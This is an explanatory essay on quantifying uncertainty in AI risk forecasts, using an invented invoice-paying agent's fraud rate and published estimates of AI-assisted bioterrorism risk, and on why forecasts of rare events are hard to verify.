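Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is about to release an agent that pays invoices. Tests suggest the agent will pay a fraudster once in 100,000 invoices, and the developer is 90% sure that this rate is right to within a factor of two. The developer expects customers to use the agent to pay ten million invoices in the first year, but is 90% sure of that figure only to within a factor of ten. An error that large is plausible, given that one group of Codex users grew 137-fold in under ten months.

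The central forecast is 100 fraudulent payments. If the two errors are independent and each is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

**combined factor = 10^√[(log₁₀ 2)² + (log₁₀ 10)²] ≈ 11**

| What the developer knows exactly | 90% range for fraudulent payments |
|---|---|
| Neither number | 9 to 1,100 |
| The harm rate | 10 to 1,000 |
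| The number of invoices | 50 to 200 |

The range comes largely from uncertainty about adoption, so even perfect tests of the model would hardly narrow it. The developer can't forecast adoption perfectly, but it can count invoices after release and decide in advance to review the agent's safeguards when the count passes, say, five million.

The central figure of 100 is also a poor basis for planning, because the range extends much further above it than below, which raises the average across possibilities to about 290. The two errors may not be independent either, since rapid growth could bring in customers who check fewer payments. If both errors always went in the same direction, the range would widen to between 5 and 2,000.

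For deliberate attacks, the relevant measure of use is how many people try to carry one out, rather than how many adopt AI. Developers' misuse reports show that some people try to misuse AI, but not how many. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, multiplies estimates of how many people have a relevant background, how many of those could make a virus, how many would escape detection, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would start an epidemic.

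Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a tiny group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI crossed two thresholds and nobody added safeguards. One threshold is a trial in which AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus. The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers of Righetti's report gave a median of 0.6%, but they weren't entirely independent because they were responding to the report.

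Breaking the problem up like this shows which numbers matter, and a new trial can replace one of the guesses with a measurement. But because the factors are multiplied together, the answer can't be more certain than the least certain factor. Righetti estimates that between one in 100 million and three in ten million people would try in a year, depending on their training. If that guess is ten times too low, so is the final figure, however good the laboratory trials are.

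### Checking forecasts of something that has never happened

If two forecasters put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and 1.5%, a year without one favours the lower forecast by only about 1%, because the two forecasts gave that outcome chances of 99.7% and 98.5%. It would take roughly 247 such years to favour the lower forecast by 20 to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

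Less extreme forecasts can also be hard to check. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Neither an attack nor five years without one could have shown that the forecast was wrong, because a 50% chance allows for both.

Researchers can check forecasts of earlier steps, such as when AI will pass a test or how many novices will succeed in a trial. A forecaster who does badly on these probably deserves less trust on the rest, but a good record is only limited evidence that the other forecasts are accurate. The 15 people who best predicted the Active Site trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%. The middle half of the group's estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold disagreement that the trial couldn't resolve.

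Comparing two forecasts by the same people may be more reliable than relying on either forecast, since someone who overestimates the risk of epidemics will overstate both. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. This threefold reduction is a better reason to adopt those safeguards than either percentage alone, though nobody can verify it directly.

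Forecasters can also state in advance how new evidence would change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They didn't expect such a result soon, predicting that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models had stopped making some of the mistakes that held novices back.
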